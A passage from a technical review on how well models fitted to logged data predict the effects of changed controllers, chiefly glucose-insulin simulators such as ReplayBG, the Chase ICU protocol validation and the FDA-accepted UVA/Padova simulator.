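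A replay's average error over a whole day can hide mistakes in the hours just after a meal or insulin dose is changed. *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity* replayed one participant's day with the lunch or its insulin dose at 50% and 150% of the original. The glucose curves differed after lunch and nearly met again after dinner. A 24-hour average would include many hours in which even a wrong response to the change has faded, so an engineer should judge a replay on the hours before that happens.

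*A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (2025) describes the procedure for fitting ReplayBG as robust but slow and computationally intensive, and proposes a neural network constrained by known physiology instead. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* (October 2026) warns against accepting such networks just because they forecast well, and tests whether they respond plausibly to changes in insulin and carbohydrate. Such tests are necessary because a network can learn a false relationship, as Prendin and colleagues' network did when it associated insulin with rising glucose.

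### Two hospital protocols as a test of reuse

The strongest comparison between a reused model's predictions and real results under a different controller comes from intensive care. *Validation of a model-based virtual trials method for tight glycemic control* (Chase, Suhaimi and colleagues, 2010) used data from a trial in Liège that randomly assigned patients to two insulin protocols. Protocol A aimed for 4.4 to 6.1 mmol/L of glucose and protocol B for 7.8 to 10.0 (1 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dl). Each protocol is a table of rules that nurses follow, so it acts as a controller even though no software runs it.

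The model describes glucose G with the equation

dG/dt = −p_G·G − S_I·G·Q/(1 + α_G·Q) + (P + E − C)/V

where Q is the effect of earlier insulin, P the glucose from food, E the liver's output, C the brain's consumption and V the volume in which glucose spreads. The constants p_G and α_G are the same for everyone. The only quantity fitted to each patient is the insulin sensitivity S_I, with a new value for every hour.

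The fitted model reproduced the recorded glucose to within 0.25%, but this is weak evidence of the model's accuracy. The 211 patients had 7,391 glucose measurements over 29,777 hours, so the fit had about four adjustable values for every measurement. A stronger test was to fit the model to patients on one protocol, run the other protocol on the fitted model, and compare the results with those of patients who had received that other protocol. The table shows medians across patients.

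| | Glucose (mmol/L) | Insulin (units per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol A in the hospital | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Protocol A simulated on its own patients | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Protocol A simulated on protocol B's patients | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Protocol B in the hospital | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Protocol B simulated on its own patients | 8.7 | 0.6 |
| Protocol B simulated on protocol A's patients | 8.3 | 0.2 |

The glucose values agree closely. Chase and colleagues report differences of 1 to 10% and conclude that the method can predict the results of a new protocol.

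Part of this agreement comes from the protocols themselves. Protocol A raises the insulin rate by 0.5 to 3 units per hour at each measurement above 6.1 mmol/L, until glucose reaches the target. If the model underestimated every patient's insulin sensitivity by half, the simulated nurses would give about twice as much insulin, and glucose would end up at nearly the same level. Guessing the middle of each target range is therefore a fairer baseline than assuming no knowledge. That guess would be wrong by 18% for protocol A and 7% for protocol B, and the model did better.

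An error in sensitivity would appear in the insulin doses, and these agree much less well. Protocol A needed 4.5 units per hour in the model fitted to protocol B's patients, about three times the hospital figure. Chase and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two other causes. Protocol B's patients had received 2.6 times as much carbohydrate, and the simulation kept that intake. The simulated nurses also measured glucose as often as the protocol requires, about twice as often as the real nurses did, and more measurements lead to more dose increases. After correcting for the measurements, they estimate that the simulated dose was 2.4 times the hospital dose, which is consistent with the extra carbohydrate.

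This explanation is plausible, but it was added after the results were known. The simulation also had to extrapolate a long way, since protocol B's patients had received a median of only 0.6 units of insulin per hour in the hospital. Chase and colleagues excluded 106 of the 175 patients on protocol B, compared with 33 of 175 on protocol A. Some were excluded because they had received no insulin, so a model fitted to their records could not show how they respond to it.

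In an earlier case, researchers in Christchurch designed a new controller, a protocol called SPRINT, in virtual trials and then introduced it in their hospital's intensive care unit. Chase and colleagues report that the clinical results agreed very closely with the simulated ones. The model was built on data from the same unit, so its predictions did not have to hold at another hospital.

### Patients who act on simulated doses

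The University of Virginia (2025) reports a study in which users of its artificial pancreas, a pump that doses insulin automatically, could simulate a change in their settings before making it. The share of time they spent in the safe glucose range rose from 72% to 77%, and their average haemoglobin A1c, a measure of glucose over several months, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. According to *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, the trial was randomised and lasted six months, and each user's settings were optimised every two weeks.

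This is a rare case of controller settings going from a personalized simulation to a real patient. The improvement shows that the whole procedure helped, but not how closely each simulation matched what happened next. A model could be useful even if it only picked the right direction for each change.

*A digital twin enhanced decision support system* reports an average prediction error of 19.2% after one hour in another randomised trial, of a dosing aid called STUDIA. The error grew over longer periods, yet patients who used the aid had fewer episodes of low glucose. Chase and colleagues' hospital model had a median error of 3.5% over one hour. The two figures reflect the quality of the inputs as well as the models, because hospital staff record every infusion, whereas people at home estimate their meals and move around.

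### What regulators have accepted

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop control. Developers can therefore test a controller in simulation instead of on animals, though they still need human trials. According to a 2026 review, *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the simulator includes 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, and also simulates errors in the glucose sensor and the pump.

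The simulator also differs greatly from a model fitted to a few logs. It has 13 differential equations and 36 parameters for each virtual patient, and its developers started from detailed measurements of 204 healthy people. The FDA accepted an updated version in 2013. Vettoretti reports that researchers later checked this version against 96 glucose traces from 24 patients and, after adding daily changes in insulin sensitivity, against 141 traces from 47 patients.

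Vettoretti's own work shows that a simulated trial may need to model more than physiology. She wanted to know whether patients could safely choose doses from a continuous sensor without confirming the reading with a finger-prick test. A clinical trial would have had to be very large to capture rare events such as severe low glucose, so she simulated one, adding models of the sensor, the finger-prick meter, the pump and the patient's decisions, including miscounted carbohydrates and late doses. In a simulated two-week trial with 100 virtual patients, skipping the finger-prick made no significant difference. She aimed to give regulators evidence about rare situations, but the results depend on how well the added models describe real people's mistakes.

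### Data, known physics and the size of the change

The three fields differ widely in how much they fit and how much they take as known.

| Study | Data behind the fit | Fitted part | Fixed part | Change tested | Real result of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatiri and colleagues | One short flight | Obstacle | Drone and sensors | New obstacle, same autopilot | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | 92,077 samples | Speed response | Steering geometry | None | – |
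| Goff and colleagues | About 6,700 hours of video | Camera images | Vehicle model | Newly trained policies | Road use, but no comparison with simulated runs |
| ReplayBG | One patient's record | Patient's parameters | Form of the equations | Different doses | Known only for virtual patients |
| Chase and colleagues | About 35 glucose readings per patient | Insulin sensitivity | Other constants | Different protocol and target | Known for a matched group |

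The amount of data needed depends mostly on what the model has to predict. Thirty-five readings can be enough for a patient because the equations already include the fact that insulin lowers glucose and roughly how fast, whereas a video model has to learn from examples how a whole street looks from half a metre further left. Fixed physics also allows larger changes to the controller, because the direction of an action's effect no longer depends on the logs. However, Beck and colleagues' software-only tests show that an error in the fixed part affects every controller version, and that no amount of fitting elsewhere reliably removes it.

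The changes to the controller were largest in intensive care, where the glucose target moved by more than 3 mmol/L. Chase and colleagues could check the result because the hospital had already run both protocols on similar patients. An engineer with logs from two controller versions can make the same check without new field tests by fitting a model to each version's logs and running the other version in it. The comparison should cover both actions and outcomes, because a good controller can reach its target in a model even when the model's estimate of the steering, thrust or insulin required is wrong.
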